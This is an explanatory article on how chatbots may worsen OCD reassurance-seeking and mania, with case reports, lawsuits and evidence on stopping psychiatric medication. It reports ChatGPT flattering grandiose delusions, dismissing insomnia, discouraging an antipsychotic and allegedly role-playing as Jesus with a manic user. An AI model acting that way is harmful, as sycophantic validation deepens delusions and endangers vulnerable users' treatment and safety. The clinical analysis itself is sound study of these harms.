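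Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that patients need to learn. How much friction someone meets depends on how quickly an answer comes, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how much of a burden it is to ask, and how often they can ask. A chatbot can remove friction in all five ways. It replies at once, often without an unsure relative's hesitation, and asking it carries no social burden. Users can describe exactly what they fear, such as a particular stain on their hand, then reword the question or regenerate the answer until it feels right. Zaboski and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which herring gull chicks pecked harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one.

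A sycophantic chatbot can add to a user's fear as well as soothe it. If someone asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, the chatbot may treat the worry as reasonable and list several very unlikely routes of infection before offering comfort, which gives the person new possibilities to worry about.

People with health anxiety have searched the web compulsively for decades. *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD* (Friars and Flynn, 2025), by two Dublin psychiatrists, describes chatbots as a further step in the same habit because, unlike a web page, they adapt their answers to each new doubt. In a post collected in *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026), someone with OCD wrote that a search engine reassured them too, but never got into the specifics as ChatGPT did.

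### What patients and clinicians report

Barkhuff analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD, of which 31 described compulsions that involved AI. Many of these posters asked a chatbot for reassurance. Others confessed supposed wrongdoing so that the chatbot would tell them it was acceptable, or had it make their decisions, such as what to study. Several knew they were performing a compulsion and asked the forum how to stop. One person thought their friends believed they had improved, because they now took their questions to ChatGPT instead. If this is common, families and therapists may mistake a hidden compulsion for recovery.

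The posts show that people use chatbots this way, but they can't be used to estimate how many do. Barkhuff selected posts that mentioned AI or ChatGPT and was the only person to categorise them. People alarmed by their chatbot use also have more reason to post about it.

Clinicians have described similar patients, usually briefly. Lisa Levine, a psychologist who specialises in OCD, had clients who used ChatGPT compulsively, according to QOSHE's *ChatGPT and OCD are a dangerous combo* (2025). Aboujaoude gives more detail about a perfectionist who travelled often for work and used to spend three to four hours planning each trip, looking for the best route, departure time and price. After he discovered chatbots, planning took him 10 to 12 hours because he could always ask for a slightly better itinerary. Aboujaoude also suspects that chatbots cause anxiety in people who never had it before,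 and says his group is trying to study this.

Avoidance is harder to observe because it consists of things people don't do. Someone with social anxiety who talks to a chatbot every evening may never learn that a conversation with a colleague would have gone well. The Iranian psychologist Javad Abbasi Jondani has proposed that chatbots encourage withdrawal by offering company without the risk of rejection. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms* that Abbasi Jondani developed the theory partly by talking to chatbots while playing people with various difficulties, and has not yet tested it on patients.

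In the German clinic survey by Diel and colleagues, patients with anxiety disorders used chatbots more often than other patients and were more likely to report that one had helped in a crisis. Both findings could arise because chatbots were helping these patients or because they were providing reassurance, which helps for a while, so patients' own opinions can't show which is happening.

Research on families adds weight to the concern. Zaboski and colleagues note that when relatives answer ritual questions or help someone avoid what they fear, symptoms often worsen and treatment tends to work less well. They argue that a chatbot that responds in the same way should have the same effect, but acknowledge that no study has tested whether its reassurance interferes with learning. They say it would count against their theory if the amount of time patients spend with AI predicted their outcomes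 more accurately than what they use it for.

### When every reply looks right

The Society of Digital Psychiatry's *SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use* trains clinicians with a hypothetical case about Ashton, a 17-year-old with OCD centred on the fear of getting skin cancer, which his father had. At 15 he spent about three hours a day checking his skin. A year of exposure-based therapy helped a great deal, but then he relapsed. He eventually told his psychologist that for two months he had been secretly uploading photographs of marks on his skin and asking an AI whether they looked cancerous. Each time, the AI suggested that the mark was not obviously concerning. He felt better briefly, then found another mark and asked again.

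The case notes describe the AI's replies as "clinically measured and medically reasonable", and the same answer would help a worried parent who asked only once. But if Ashton asked 40 times and got 40 accurate replies, the chatbot would get full marks on a test that graded each reply separately, even though he lost most of what he had gained in therapy.

Many tests measure safety by rating single replies, so they can miss the repetition. Rating a whole conversation helps only if the repetition occurs within it. The automated judge that Weilnhammer and colleagues used rated chatbots' behaviour as least concerning with simulated users who had OCD. Those conversations may have been safer, but none went beyond ten turns, so the test could not have detected someone returning with the same question every night for two months. A chatbot without memory of earlier conversations could not detect this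 pattern either.

Refusing to reassure anyone would not solve the problem. One person in Barkhuff's collection hated AI but turned to it because they were afraid they would hurt themselves if nobody reassured them. Some people with OCD have unwanted thoughts of suicide that horrify them, and they need to learn to let the thoughts pass without seeking certainty, whereas someone who wants to die needs urgent help. The two may type almost the same words, and Zaboski and colleagues advise clinicians to assess intrusive thoughts and suicidal thinking separately. If it is unclear which applies, a chatbot should ask about intent and safety, even if the question gives a person with OCD something new to worry about.

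### Coaching exposure and finding care

Chatbots' patience makes them well suited to compulsive checking, but it could also make them good coaches. Exposure therapy involves a lot of work between sessions, without a therapist present. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that patients who cannot think of exposure exercises could ask a chatbot for help, or use one to rehearse resisting a compulsion when the urge arises. Some people in Barkhuff's collection were considering using AI to structure their exposure work. Another reported that ChatGPT had refused to answer any more reassurance questions and kept refusing.

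The same request to a chatbot can be practice or a compulsion, depending on when the person stops. Drafting and ranking a list of feared situations is practice if the person then closes the app, but it becomes a ritual with therapeutic content if they revise the list every night until it feels "just right". Zaboski and colleagues regard this difference as an important sign. They also ask whether the patient can gradually manage without the chatbot, and whether its help leaves the feared outcome uncertain. For example, a chatbot can help someone plan to touch a door handle and not wash, but if it adds that door handles are perfectly safe, it removes the doubt that the exercise is supposed to leave in place.

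For patients who already use a chatbot compulsively, Zaboski and colleagues propose cutting down in steps. They warn against banning chatbots altogether, since a patient may depend on one for ordinary tasks such as writing emails. A patient might begin by allowing one question with no rewording, then make small decisions before consulting the chatbot, and later make them without it. Nobody has yet evaluated this plan. Advice on the International OCD Foundation's website (IOCDF, 2026) includes setting a five-minute timer when the urge to ask arises and gradually lengthening the delay.

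Chatbots could also lead people to treatment. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues suggest that they could help people practise skills during mild or moderate distress and direct those with more serious problems to human care. They concede that a referral helps little where the waiting list is long. They and Abbasi Jondani also warn that people comforted by a chatbot may put off getting help. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues suggest two warning signs: distress that keeps rising despite repeated use, and growing reliance on the chatbot without any improvement in daily life.

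Sheppard Pratt, a psychiatric hospital in Maryland, recommends that patients tell a chatbot to remember they have OCD and to give less reassurance, much as a therapist might coach a relative. Zaboski and colleagues think such instructions can help, but current models follow them imperfectly, and a distressed person can open a new session without them. Testing whether the instructions still work can also become a compulsion. Only people who know they have OCD can use this approach, and Barkhuff cites a report that up to 75% of OCD cases in the United States are undiagnosed.

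## Bipolar disorder: how a chatbot can feed a manic episode

People with depression often ask a chatbot for comfort, while someone in a manic episode is more likely to bring an idea they are already sure of and want help carrying it out. If the chatbot agrees, the person may act on it the same night.

### Why mania is a special case

Mania raises a person's confidence while weakening the judgement that would normally check it. Thoughts come quickly and seem to fit together, so a business plan or a theory of physics can feel finished before the person has tested any of it. The person also becomes less aware of being ill, mistaking sleeplessness for good health and describing it that way. A chatbot may therefore receive a lively, articulate account of a breakthrough that doesn't mention the writer has been awake for two days.

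Someone with bipolar disorder can become manic after a night without sleep. Mania then makes sleep feel unnecessary, and losing more sleep can worsen the episode. At four in the morning most friends are in bed, and one who answered the phone would probably tell the caller to get some sleep. A chatbot replies at any hour, and each reply gives the person something new to answer, which can keep them awake.

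People also find it exhausting to talk with someone who is manic. They interrupt, look worried or ring a relative, and any of these reactions might help the manic person realize that something is wrong. Dohnány and colleagues expect chatbots to pose more risk when an illness affects how people revise their beliefs and test them against reality, and mania can affect both.

### What ChatGPT told a man in a manic episode

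Two London clinicians, Shah and Morrin (2026), published one of the first clinical case reports to quote the chatbot, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. Their patient was a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. At a recreational event, he took a large amount of psilocybin ("magic") mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next week he was euphoric, agitated and unusually sociable with strangers, and he slept about five hours in total over six nights.

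He also spent long periods talking to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for what he called "post-psychedelic integration", or making sense of a drug experience afterwards. His partner and a friend were worried and went with him to an emergency department. By then he believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its connection with AI.

The man later gave Shah and Morrin a transcript that begins after the drug use and ends while he was waiting in the emergency department for doctors to detain him. As his ideas became grander, ChatGPT praised them more. When he asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire, it told him he had "a billion-pound brain". When he asked whether his clarity of mind was comparable to an AI's, it replied that together they were "borderline cosmic". It suggested ways to brand and promote his message. He told doctors it had also encouraged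 him to contact an academic who worked on AI and neuroscience.

ChatGPT also explained away his symptoms. When he reported insomnia, it told him, "You're just glowing from the inside out." When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". This was bad reasoning, because the man could notice that he wasn't sleeping without recognising that his beliefs were false. By the same logic, nobody who asked about mania could be told they might be manic. Once he was in hospital, ChatGPT suggested that other people could easily mistake an experience as intense as his for a mental health crisis.

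Some of the chatbot's advice was sensible. It told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness", which could have encouraged him to quit.

The man does not ask for flattery in the transcript, but Shah and Morrin acknowledge that he may have done so in a chat they did not see.

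### The refusal of olanzapine and the recovery

Doctors in the emergency department prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine, but the man declined it and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him. In the transcript, ChatGPT discouraged him from taking olanzapine and recommended supplements to "support your body's chemistry". Doctors judged that he lacked the capacity to agree to admission and detained him under the Mental Health Act, which allows up to 28 days of compulsory assessment and initial treatment.

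On the ward he agreed to take the drug. He also received sleeping tablets, psychological therapy and a care plan with the instruction "no ChatGPT". The team compared the ban to protecting a manic patient from noise and bright light. It restricted his right to receive information, but Shah and Morrin considered it proportionate because he lacked the capacity to make decisions about his chatbot use, the ban was temporary, and staff kept it under review.

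Over two weeks, he began to sleep normally, his speech slowed and his grandiose beliefs weakened. After going home, he described the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis" and agreed to keep the restriction.

He had not fully recovered when he entered a private hospital as a voluntary patient. Staff found that he was hypomanic, and he again declined olanzapine against medical advice. This time doctors judged that he had the capacity to refuse, so they stopped the drug. He continued to improve during the six-week stay. Shah and Morrin do not attribute the second refusal to a chatbot, and his poor insight may also have contributed to the first.

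Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the likelier cause of the episode and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. The man had also lost a lot of sleep, owed money from gambling and was under stress at work. It is also hard to tell what helped him recover, because he stopped using recreational drugs, slept, took olanzapine and gave up ChatGPT at about the same time. The transcript is much better evidence of what ChatGPT told him than of how its replies affected him.

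The patient himself thought ChatGPT had made things worse. After he recovered, he wrote that he had trusted it because AI had worked reliably for him at home and at work for years. As he grew attached to it, he began to ignore his family, friends and doctors. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, and its response suggested that he speak to a doctor or other healthcare professional.

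### A first episode without drugs

A Danish case lacks the largest complication of the London one. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), by Klaus Munkholm and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, describes a man in his twenties who did not use drugs and had no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then asked it for advice on self-development and gradually discussed very personal matters with it.

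Within eight weeks he had severe mania, with delusions about the tariffs that the United States imposed in April 2025. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to protect Europe by predicting the stock market. According to Munkholm and Østergaard, ChatGPT consistently strengthened these beliefs. He contacted several politicians about his method.

He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, but staff later gave him sedatives (benzodiazepines) against his will. His mania and delusions gradually resolved after he left. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full time.

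Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It is stronger evidence than the London case because no drugs were involved. Even so, the student might have become manic without ChatGPT. Bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, sometimes in people with no family history, and finishing a thesis may have left him stressed and short of sleep. His heavy chatbot use could also have been an early sign of the episode, since people entering mania tend to talk and write more.

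### Østergaard's four mechanisms

In a 2025 paper, *Emotion contagion through interaction with generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Østergaard had already proposed how a chatbot might contribute to mania. Emotion contagion is the ordinary tendency to catch another person's mood. A chatbot can match the tone of an excited message, and the user may respond as they would to an excited friend.

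*When the market asks no price* lists four ways a chatbot could worsen mania, taken from Østergaard's paper. It could reinforce elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts, encourage goal-directed activity (the burst of projects and plans typical of mania) and reduce sleep.

The evidence is best for mood and activity, because ChatGPT encouraged both in the London transcript. It matched the man's excitement with praise and gave him practical help in spreading his message. Experiments also provide some support. Shah and Morrin cite work by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. In conversations simulated by Weilnhammer and colleagues, chatbots' replies worsened faster with manic users than with depressed ones. None of this shows that a chatbot can raise the mood of a real person with bipolar disorder, and an overconfident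 person isn't necessarily becoming manic.

Evidence on how chatbots affect racing thoughts comes almost entirely from patients' recollections. The London patient described the conversation as "never-ending because the computer can always reply". A human listener usually can't keep up with someone who jumps between five ideas in a minute, but a chatbot can respond to each idea with several paragraphs. Those responses could plausibly speed up the person's thoughts, but they might also slow them down by giving the person something to read.

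The effect on sleep is the hardest to establish. Mania and some drugs keep people awake, and people who are awake all night have more time to talk to a chatbot. Researchers would need to record sleep and chatbot use each night to see which changed first. If Østergaard is right about sleep, making chatbots less sycophantic would solve only part of the problem, because someone with bipolar disorder could stay up all night with a chatbot that never endorsed a delusion and still become manic from the lost sleep.

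### Lines v. OpenAI

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman over his conversations with ChatGPT. He had told the chatbot about his disorder and his medication months before those conversations. His lawyers at the legal organisation Tech Justice Law filed the case in San Francisco on 1 July 2026. The seven claims include product liability, negligence and unfair competition (Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*). The allegations that follow come from the organisation's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

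Lines began using ChatGPT in 2023 for recipes, powerlifting and questions about the stock market. He was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024. Later press reports say it was bipolar I, the form that involves at least one full manic episode. By that autumn he was discussing more personal matters with GPT-4o, including his diagnosis and treatment. ChatGPT's memory feature was on by default and he left it on.

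In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight to Chicago and got into an altercation with staff. The plane diverted to Denver, where he was forcibly removed. On 1 March he told ChatGPT that he believed he was the "son of man", a biblical title for Jesus, but was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion". ChatGPT allegedly called his experience a powerful spiritual awakening and told him that "doubt is part of the journey", which turned his doubt, a sign of remaining insight, into further support for the delusion.

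ChatGPT also allegedly encouraged Lines to look for new evidence. When he mentioned that American Express had recorded a call in which he invoked Jesus Christ, it acknowledged that banks routinely record calls, but asked whether institutions might be "reacting to something divine within you". It told him to watch for patterns, and that strange reactions from other people could be confirmation. Strangers do react oddly to a man who tells them he is Jesus, so following that advice would seem to confirm his belief.

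Later in March, according to the complaint, ChatGPT wrote as Jesus and promised to appear to Lines in person. Lines objected that this was "GPT manipulation", but the role-play continued. He lost sleep and withdrew from friends and family. When Jesus did not appear, Lines became angry and then desperate. In late March he attempted suicide. He alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his wish to die, told him that others would carry on unaffected, and failed to direct him to a crisis line. He spent almost two weeks in hospital, then moved to a rehabilitation unit. He resumed the conversations while still recovering, and alleges that ChatGPT kept telling him he was divine.

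His diagnosis is central to the case. A psychiatrist would suspect mania as soon as a patient with known bipolar disorder claimed to be Jesus. The complaint argues that OpenAI's systems had the same information and used it to make replies more intimate instead of more cautious. It does not allege that ChatGPT advised him to stop his medication.

ChatGPT may not have caused Lines's manic episode. He was manic on the flight nearly three weeks before the first reply that the complaint quotes as confirming his delusion, although it alleges that longer and less objective answers had encouraged his interest in religion before then. He had also had a traumatic brain injury in 2013. The complaint argues that OpenAI should have recognised the problem, citing research that religious delusions occur in roughly 15% to 33% of manic episodes, but this figure also means that people often develop such beliefs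 without a chatbot. Some of ChatGPT's replies advised him to seek professional help, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (2026), which summarises reporting by Ars Technica.

The complaint also says that when Lines tried a similar request on 30 October 2025, ChatGPT replied that it could not "role-play or impersonate a divine being". Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced changes to how it handles sensitive conversations. Lines's lawyers argue that the company could have prevented the harm all along. The reply is good evidence that OpenAI could prevent this role-play by October, but weaker evidence that the same fix was ready in March.

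OpenAI said in response to the suit that it trains its models to encourage people who express thoughts of self-harm to seek real-world help (Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026)). In September the company expressed regret over what had happened and said it was still working with experts to improve its safeguards, according to Monitor's *ChatGPT Američana prepričeval, da je Jezus* (2026).

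Lines is seeking damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to automatically end conversations about suicide or self-harm and put safety warnings in its marketing. The claims were still unproven when Ars Technica published *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* on 9 September 2026.

### Jacob Irwin and other reported cases

Jacob Irwin, who was 30, had long used ChatGPT to solve IT problems. In March 2025 he asked it to assess his amateur theory of faster-than-light travel. Futurism, drawing on an investigation by the Wall Street Journal, reports that ChatGPT told him the theory was correct and that he could bend time. When he suspected he was unwell, it assured him he was mentally sound. Within months he had been hospitalized three times, lost his job and been diagnosed with a severe manic episode.

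Darian DeCruise, a Georgia college student, similarly alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT convinced him he was a prophet, and that this led to psychosis and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder (OECD, *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis*, 2026).

Irwin and Lines expressed doubts about their own state of mind, as the London patient did when he asked about mania. These were valuable chances to suggest seeing a doctor, because someone whose mania gets worse may soon stop asking. Irwin's first conversations about physics and the worst of Lines's alleged exchanges took place before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in late April 2025, so that update cannot explain how either case began.

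Nobody knows how common such cases are. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin put at 560,000 people. The Lines complaint gives a figure of about 800,000, but 0.07% of the 800 million users it cites is 560,000. The estimate does not separate mania from psychosis, and it includes people who would have become ill without a chatbot. Østergaard's group has searched Danish psychiatric records for harm linked to chatbot use.

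### Spending and leaving work

A manic plan can look ordinary in a transcript, which makes it harder to recognise than a dramatic delusion. Suppose that in one night a woman asks a chatbot for a bakery name, a list of ovens, a comparison of business loans and a resignation letter. A general-purpose chatbot is built to help with all of these, but her husband would know that she had never mentioned a bakery before Sunday and had hardly slept since.

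A more careful chatbot could ask when she had the idea and how she had been sleeping, particularly if she had mentioned a bipolar diagnosis. It could still help with the bakery name, but suggest that she sleep and talk to someone she trusts before borrowing money or resigning. Some people with bipolar disorder agree on rules like this with their family while they are well. The chatbot would sometimes be wrong, and people with the diagnosis would reasonably resent having every ambition treated as a symptom. But waiting a few days does little harm if the plan is sound.

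### Hypomania and bipolar depression

Hypomania is easy to mistake for recovery, especially after months of depression. Someone might write, "I'm finally myself again. I only need four hours' sleep and I've signed up for three courses." A chatbot would probably congratulate them, and a safety system that looked for delusions or suicidal statements would not flag the message. A better reply would acknowledge their relief, then ask whether they felt tired after so little sleep and whether earlier episodes had started this way. If the answers suggest hypomania, the chatbot should suggest contacting whoever prescribes their medication that day, while they can still recognise that something may be wrong.

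Outside observation matters because a chatbot relies on what the user reports. During the London patient's second hospital stay, staff noted raised mood and increased creativity, but also poor concentration and poor insight, whereas he might well have told a chatbot only about the creativity.

In bipolar depression, a chatbot can reinforce hopelessness and withdrawal, as it can in any depression. It can also give advice that is reasonable for ordinary depression but risky in bipolar disorder, such as suggesting that the user ask a doctor about an antidepressant without mentioning the risk of mania. Someone first diagnosed with ordinary depression may not think to mention past periods of high energy unless the chatbot asks.

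Depression after mania can also involve real losses. If a man has spent his family's savings and is in debt, a chatbot that calls his guilt a distortion will seem to have ignored what he told it. It should acknowledge that the money is gone but still dispute his conclusion that his family would be better off without him.

Some people have symptoms of mania and depression at once, which psychiatrists call mixed features. They may be despairing but also restless, sleepless and impulsive, and their risk of suicide is high. A chatbot could mistake the extra energy for improvement and miss that danger.

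## Stopping psychiatric medication: kinds of non-adherence and their risks

Medication non-adherence means not taking a medicine as agreed with the prescriber, whether by choice or by accident. In *Psychotropic medication non-adherence and its associated factors* (Semahegn, Torpey and colleagues, 2020), non-adherence includes never collecting a prescription, ending a course early, taking more or less than the agreed amount, and taking a dose at the wrong time.

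### Kinds of non-adherence

Non-adherence is unintentional when someone wants to take the medicine but can't, for example because they forget, misunderstand the instructions or can't afford it. It is intentional when they decide against it. Horne, Chapman and colleagues (2013) draw this distinction in *Understanding Patients' Adherence-Related Beliefs about Medicines Prescribed for Long-Term Conditions* because the two problems need different solutions. A pill box may help a man who forgets his evening dose, but not one who skips it because it makes him sluggish at work.

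Non-adherence can also be partial. Researchers often count people as adherent if they take at least 80% of their medication. According to *Psycho-demographic and clinical predictors of medication adherence*, experts estimate that people with bipolar disorder commonly take only 51% to 70% of their recommended doses. Many of them could truthfully tell a doctor they are taking a drug while having too little of it in their blood for it to work.

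People who stop a medication completely may do so all at once or taper, which means reducing the dose in steps. Someone who follows a taper agreed with their psychiatrist is adherent throughout, even though they end up off the medication, but tapering in secret is non-adherence, however carefully it is done.

### When stopping is the right decision

Deprescribing is the planned reduction or withdrawal of a drug whose risks or burdens now outweigh its benefits. There is a reasonable case for deprescribing antidepressants more often. *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice* notes that guidelines typically recommend six to 12 months of treatment for a single episode of moderate to severe depression, yet Australians take antidepressants for about four years on average. Some patients wrongly believe that treatment is for life, or mistake withdrawal symptoms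 for a sign that they still need the drug.

The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., claims that doctors overprescribe SSRIs, the most common group of antidepressants, according to WBUR's *RFK Jr. is pushing to wean Americans off SSRIs* (2026). Someone who asks a chatbot about stopping an SSRI may therefore have heard a public official recommend it.

Advice alone seldom gets long-term users to stop. In the Dutch trial *Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication*, researchers sent family doctors a letter recommending that certain patients stop, with a tapering plan. Four of the 70 patients in that group stopped successfully, compared with six of 76 in the control group. *Structured Online Support to Inform and Assist Antidepressant Deprescribing in Primary Care* reports that more than half of the patients who received the recommendation rejected it after discussing it with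 their doctor, often because they feared a relapse or had struggled with tapering before. These patients had taken antidepressants for years, so the result may not apply to someone who started a month ago and already has doubts.

### How common non-adherence is

Semahegn and colleagues combined 35 studies and found non-adherence in 50% of patients with major depression and 44% of those with bipolar disorder. *Clinical and Sociodemographic Correlates of Poor Medication Adherence* (Bartoli, Cavaleri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of bipolar disorder, excluding any that relied only on patients' own reports or pharmacy records. The rate of poor adherence still varied widely, from 13.9% to 69.3%, partly because the studies measured it differently and recruited different patients.

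It is fair to say that about half of people with either illness don't take their medication as prescribed. This includes people who miss a few doses a week as well as those who have quit.

### Why people stop

Side effects are an obvious reason for stopping psychiatric medication. *Lithium Treatment Over the Lifespan in Bipolar Disorders* lists diarrhoea, tremor, weight gain and kidney problems among lithium's most common side effects. Kidney damage can make it medically necessary to stop lithium, so it is reasonable for patients to worry about it.

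Some people also stop taking medication because they feel well. Someone who has taken lithium for three years without an episode can't tell from daily experience whether the drug is working or they no longer need it. They may also doubt the diagnosis, particularly if their only manic episode followed drug use or weeks of overwork. Stigma is another reason to stop, since a daily tablet reminds them of an illness they may be hiding from a flatmate or employer.

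Some people stop taking medication because they miss parts of their illness. After months of feeling flat, a person with bipolar disorder may remember the energy and confidence of hypomania more vividly than the debts that followed. Semahegn and colleagues cite a German study in which some patients with schizophrenia said that missing their voices or a feeling of power was a reason they stopped antipsychotics.

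Mania can lead people to stop taking medication by reducing their insight into their illness. Bartoli and colleagues found that poorly adherent patients had markedly lower insight, had had more manic episodes, and were more likely to misuse cannabis or alcohol. The evidence was generally weak, and cause and effect could run in either direction, because missing medication can also bring on mania.

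### The necessity-concerns framework

Horne and colleagues reduce many of these reasons to two beliefs, how much a person thinks they need the medicine (necessity) and how much they worry about what it might do to them (concerns). People are more likely to take a drug when their sense of need outweighs their worries.

A woman who has been stable on lithium for two years may decide to stop taking it. She feels well, so she sees less need for the drug, and her hands shake in meetings, so she worries more about taking it. She would be stopping because she had weighed her need for the drug against her worries, not because she was careless or confused.

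A conversation can change both beliefs. If a friend or a chatbot tells her that she sounds completely recovered, she may feel less need for lithium. If the chatbot lists kidney failure as a side effect without saying how likely it is or that blood tests can detect early damage, she may worry more. A good doctor addresses the same beliefs by explaining that the lithium may be keeping her well and that the tremor can be treated.

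Horne and colleagues tested the framework by combining 94 studies of 25,072 people with long-term conditions, including depression and bipolar disorder. People who believed more strongly that they needed their medication had higher odds of adherence (odds ratio 1.74), while those with stronger concerns about it had about half the odds (0.50). However, most of the studies measured beliefs and adherence at the same time, and people who have stopped a drug may then decide that they never needed it.

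*Integrated Psychological–Behavioral Predictive Model Using Explainable Machine Learning*, a recent study of psychiatric patients, found a small correlation (0.13) between necessity beliefs and how patients said they took their medicine. It was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other psychological factors. The framework describes well how people weigh a decision, but changing someone's belief will not reliably change what they do.

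### Relapse and suicide after stopping lithium

The most worrying data concern lithium. *History of Suicide Prevention with Lithium Treatment* describes a study of 360 people with bipolar disorder before, during and after long-term treatment. Suicides and life-threatening attempts were 6.4 times as frequent before treatment as during it. Within several months of stopping, the risk of suicidal acts rose 20-fold, then later returned to its pre-treatment level. If the 20-fold rise is relative to the rate on lithium, the risk soon after stopping was about three times what it had been before treatment, so losing the drug's protection cannot fully explain the rise.

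The absolute numbers are smaller than "20-fold" suggests. Across 22 studies, about 1.6 in every 1,000 patients taking lithium died by suicide each year, compared with 8.8 in every 1,000 not taking it.

Stopping quickly seems to be riskier than stopping gradually. In the study of 360 people, the early suicidal risk was twice as high in those who stopped in under two weeks as in those who took longer. *Lithium Treatment Over the Lifespan in Bipolar Disorders* describes a study of 64 patients in which 94% of those who stopped rapidly had relapsed within five years, compared with 53% of those who stopped gradually.

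These figures probably exaggerate the effect of stopping. The start of a manic episode may itself cause someone to stop their tablets abruptly. *Suicide risk in Veterans Health Administration patients with mental health diagnoses* warns that differences between the people who stop and those who continue may explain part of the raised suicide risk. In a Swedish study, *Clinical course and need for hospital admission after lithium discontinuation*, 54% of patients stopped lithium, and how quickly they did so was not significantly associated with hospital admissions. Whether they had consulted a doctor first appeared to matter more.

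Even with these doubts, stopping lithium suddenly and alone isn't worth the risk. Stopping gradually under supervision takes only a few weeks longer, and it gives someone else a chance to notice if the wish to stop is an early sign of mania.

### Relapse after stopping antidepressants

The evidence on antidepressants is better because researchers have randomly assigned people to stop or continue. In *Trial of Discontinuation vs Maintenance of Antidepressants in Primary Care*, Lewis, Marston and colleagues report on ANTLER, a trial of 478 patients from 150 British general practices. All had taken an antidepressant for at least nine months, most for more than three years, and felt well enough to consider stopping. Half continued, while the other half tapered over one or two months and then took a placebo. Neither patients nor their doctors knew who was in which group.

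Over a year, 92 of the 238 people who continued (39%) and 135 of the 240 assigned to stop (56%) relapsed. For every 100 people who stop, that is about 18 extra relapses. About 39 would have relapsed anyway, and about 44 stop without relapsing. *Discontinuation of antidepressants after remission with antidepressant medication in major depressive disorder* combined 40 trials and found a similar difference, with relapse rates of 21% on an antidepressant and 40% on placebo.

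ANTLER's figure has limits because only 6% of the patients invited by letter or during an appointment responded, and the trial excluded people taking paroxetine or venlafaxine, which are particularly hard to stop. Some of the relapses it counted may also have been withdrawal symptoms, because two weeks of low mood with poor sleep could meet its definition of relapse.

Restarting the drug usually works, but in one study covered by *Loss of responsiveness on reinstatement of antidepressants after treatment interruption*, 26% of 58 patients who went back on duloxetine did not respond.

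Psychological therapy during a slow taper may reduce the risk of relapse. A large review of trials concluded in December 2025 that the combination was as effective at preventing relapse as staying on the drug. Several specialists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies* welcomed the finding, but the psychiatrist Sameer Jauhar noted that it rested on less than 5% of the participants. In those trials, between about a quarter and over half of the people in the taper-and-therapy groups were still taking antidepressants or had restarted them. The result is encouraging for supervised tapering, but it doesn't show that therapy can replace the drug for most people.

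### The dispute over antidepressant withdrawal

Withdrawal is the body's reaction to losing a drug it has adapted to, while relapse is the return of the illness. According to the Canadian depression guideline, *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, withdrawal symptoms include insomnia, nausea, poor balance and flu-like feelings. They usually start within days and pass within a few weeks, though some people report severe symptoms that last for months.

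Withdrawal can also cause anxiety and low mood, which are easy to mistake for relapse. *Emotional distress when stopping antidepressants appears to be due to withdrawal* (Dolan, 2026) describes research suggesting that a sudden surge of distress after stopping is usually withdrawal, especially when it comes with dizziness or other physical symptoms. Someone who confuses the two may restart a drug they no longer need, or wait for a real relapse to pass.

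Researchers disagree about how many people have withdrawal symptoms after stopping antidepressants. The current argument began with a 2024 review by Jonathan Henssler and colleagues, which gave fairly reassuring figures. Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025) reanalysed its data in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal* and got a much higher figure.

| Estimate | Basis | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
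| Original review, any symptom | 62 groups of patients who stopped an antidepressant | 31% |
| Original review, minus symptoms after stopping a placebo | Comparison across different sets of studies | About 15% |
| Original review, minus symptoms after stopping a placebo | Only trials that included both groups | 8% |
| Original review, severe symptoms | 19 studies | 3% |
| Reanalysis, any symptom | Five studies (601 people) that asked about withdrawal systematically | 55% |

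Moncrieff and colleagues argue that most of the original studies were not designed to detect withdrawal. Many recorded only symptoms that patients mentioned unprompted, and in about half of the studies people had taken the drug for less than three months. Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025), in *Double counting, double standards*, reply that the reanalysis discarded 97% of the patients and ignored the placebo results. Headaches and poor sleep are common in the general population, and in one trial 44% of people reported "withdrawal" symptoms after stopping a placebo.

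Horowitz, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful*, answer that subtracting placebo symptoms treats an ordinary headache as equal to disabling dizziness. In a survey they cite, the odds of withdrawal were ten times as high for people who had taken antidepressants for more than two years as for those treated for under six months. But only 18% of the people invited responded, and those who had suffered most had more reason to respond.

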